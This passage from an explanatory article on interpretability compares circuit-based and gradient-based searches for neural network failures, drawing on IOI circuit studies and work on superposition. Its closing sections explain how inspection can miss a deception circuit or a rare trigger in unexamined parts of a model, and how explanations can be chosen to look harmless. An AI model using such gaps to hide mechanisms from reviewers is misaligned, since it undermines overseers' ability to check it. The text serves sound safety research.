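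Circuits miss errors only partly because errors are rare in the data used to find the circuits. On a set of science questions, the language model Gemma-2 got 38% of the examples used to find the circuit wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of the connections kept 80.3% of the model's right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. In another test, Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the weight when they searched for an IOI circuit. This raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

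Networks also tend to make errors on close calls, where a slight inaccuracy in the circuit can change the answer. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that were equally close, several of the gaps on the science questions shrank, but the gap remained for every IOI circuit in the table.

They then tried to find the missing computation by adding 63 outputs of attention heads, at particular positions in the sentence, back to the hand-made IOI circuit. On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 errors, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%. Agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Restoring similar sets of heads chosen at random reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors, so much of the improvement came from the particular heads they chose.

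Many of the restored heads carry information about the object in the sentence. This information affects other heads that normally stop the network from repeating the giver's name. For the 137 errors that only the extended circuit reproduced, Zhang and colleagues replaced what these heads read from the object with what they would have read from the word "snack". This produced the right name in 107 cases.

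The worst cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found had already suggested that the object contributes to errors, and these interventions show one way it can produce a wrong answer. A tester can now revise the abstraction so that the object affects the choice of name, then look for objects that mislead the network especially often. But Zhang and colleagues don't know which property of the object matters, so the tester would still have to guess. They also needed a supply of known errors to find the missing heads, which no one would have found from the original circuit.

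### Gradient search needs no abstraction

It may be better to search for failures without an abstraction. A gradient shows how to change an input so that a chosen wrong answer becomes more likely, and an attacker follows it in small steps until the network fails. Computing the gradient uses the entire network, including everything an abstraction would leave out.

The part that an incomplete abstraction omits may cause many of the failures found using gradients. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples, and perhaps the main one. Superposition is the overlap between directions that lets a network represent more features than it has dimensions.

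Here is an example with invented numbers. A network recognises sharks by reading one direction in its activations, and 100 unrelated features each have an overlap of 0.05 with that direction. Increasing each of them by 0.1 changes the "shark" reading by

$$100 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.5$$

which could be enough to change the answer, although no single feature has changed much. An abstraction that treats the features as separate variables predicts no change at all. On ordinary inputs, the small effects mostly cancel, so the abstraction would also do well in most tests. An attacker who follows the gradient makes them all add up. Compact proofs have to allow for the same kind of alignment.

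In toy models, Gorton and Lewis found that changing the amount of superposition changes how robust a network is, and that training a network to resist attacks changes its superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they tested only the second effect. So the evidence that superposition causes adversarial examples, rather than just varying with robustness, comes from the toy models.

Ilyas and colleagues gave a different explanation in 2019. They argued that networks use patterns in images that are real and useful but too subtle for people to notice, and that attackers change those patterns. An abstraction whose variables all have names people understand would probably omit these patterns too. Both explanations suggest that a compact abstraction will miss many of the failures a gradient search can find.

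Gradient search also takes less work and computing power. It runs automatically and often takes no more than a few hundred steps. Gao and colleagues needed a day of work per circuit and a network that takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense one of the same ability. Gradient search is usually the better method to try first if the only question is whether a network can fail.

There are exceptions, because the attacker needs access to the weights and a numerical measure of failure that changes gradually with the input. The flawed adding network gives the right total for eight plus nine and the wrong one for nine plus nine, so its output on the first pair doesn't help the attacker find the second. The hash-computing model in Wu and Hilton's counterexample is an extreme case.

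An abstraction can help by giving the search a target other than the final answer. In the bracket-counting network, for example, you could search for text that maximizes the difference between the depth signal and the true depth. That difference may grow steadily long before the final answer changes.

The bigger advantage of an abstraction is that it explains which inputs fail. A gradient search returns individual inputs, often an image with invisible noise or a string of odd tokens, and you may not learn what else would fool the network. The analysis of the bracket counter predicts that long nested lists cause errors. That prediction covers an unlimited number of inputs, including ordinary code that nobody wrote as an attack. It also suggests that making the network less sensitive to text length would help.

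An automated search over features that people recognise can provide some of this advantage. Casper and colleagues report that their patches worked as printed objects and were more coherent and better disguised than patches made by changing individual pixels. People can look at such a patch, guess why it works and test the guess with a natural image. But the guess is a small hypothesis about the network's mechanism, so this approach combines search with abstraction more than it replaces abstraction.

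Neither attacks based on an explanation nor attacks found with gradients clearly transfer better to other networks. The long-list attack worked on dense networks, presumably because they also dilute the signal when they estimate depth. Adversarial examples found with gradients also often work on other networks trained on similar data, though not reliably. However, an explanation gives you some idea of when to expect transfer. For example, a network that counts brackets exactly should resist the long-list attack, and you can check this before you rely on it.

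Settling the comparison would require running both methods on the same language model with the same budget, then counting the kinds of failure each finds. Counting individual inputs would favour gradient search, which can produce thousands of examples of a single weakness.

### What an unsuccessful search shows

Suppose a tester tries 1,000 inputs that an abstraction suggests, and the network gets all of them right. If the network failed on 3% of such inputs, the chance of this result would be $0.97^{1000}$, or about 6 in 100 trillion. The tester can conclude that the suspected weakness is much rarer than they thought, or doesn't exist. The abstraction may be wrong about the step where the weakness seemed to be, or another part of the network may compensate for it.

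If the inputs were a random sample from a well-defined class, the tester can also bound the failure rate. For example, if the class is nested lists of 500 to 1,000 items and the network answers correctly on all 1,000 sampled lists, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 0.3% of such lists. These tests don't cover lists of 5,000 items, brackets in comments, or failures that the abstraction gives no reason to look for.

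A search inside a simplified model is even harder to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls such a model a proxy and this difficulty the proxy fidelity problem. Even if a proxy gives the same outputs as the original model, it may contain mechanisms that the original lacks and omit others that the original has.

When a tester uses a proxy to look for adversarial examples, an extra mechanism in the proxy does little harm. It leads to a bad suggestion, which the tester can rule out by running the original network once. A mechanism missing from the proxy is much worse because it leads to no suggestion, and the tester has no sign that they have overlooked it. Finding no deception circuit in a proxy therefore doesn't show that the original is safe.

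Searching the original network directly doesn't fully solve the problem, because people usually examine only part of it. In the survey's hypothetical example, an analysis covers 30% of a model's computation, so a dangerous mechanism could be in the other 70%. The survey recommends that researchers state exactly what they examined, for example by reporting that they found nothing among the components and connections with the top 10% of attribution scores (estimates of how much each contributes to the output).

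A coverage figure can't be read as a probability of safety, though. The hand-made IOI circuit accounts for nearly 99% of the network's answers but misses most of the network's errors. According to the survey, nobody knows how to measure how much a high-level model leaves out, because that would require understanding the computation the model is supposed to explain.

Somebody may also have chosen the inputs to make the explanation look harmless. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that their results on how easily such explanations change could help an adversary mislead people with an interpretation. A tester should therefore also run random and gradient-based searches on the original network. If these find nothing either, the evidence is stronger, because both methods can reveal failures caused by parts of the network that the abstraction omits. But they can still miss a rare trigger that random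 samples don't contain and no gradient points to.
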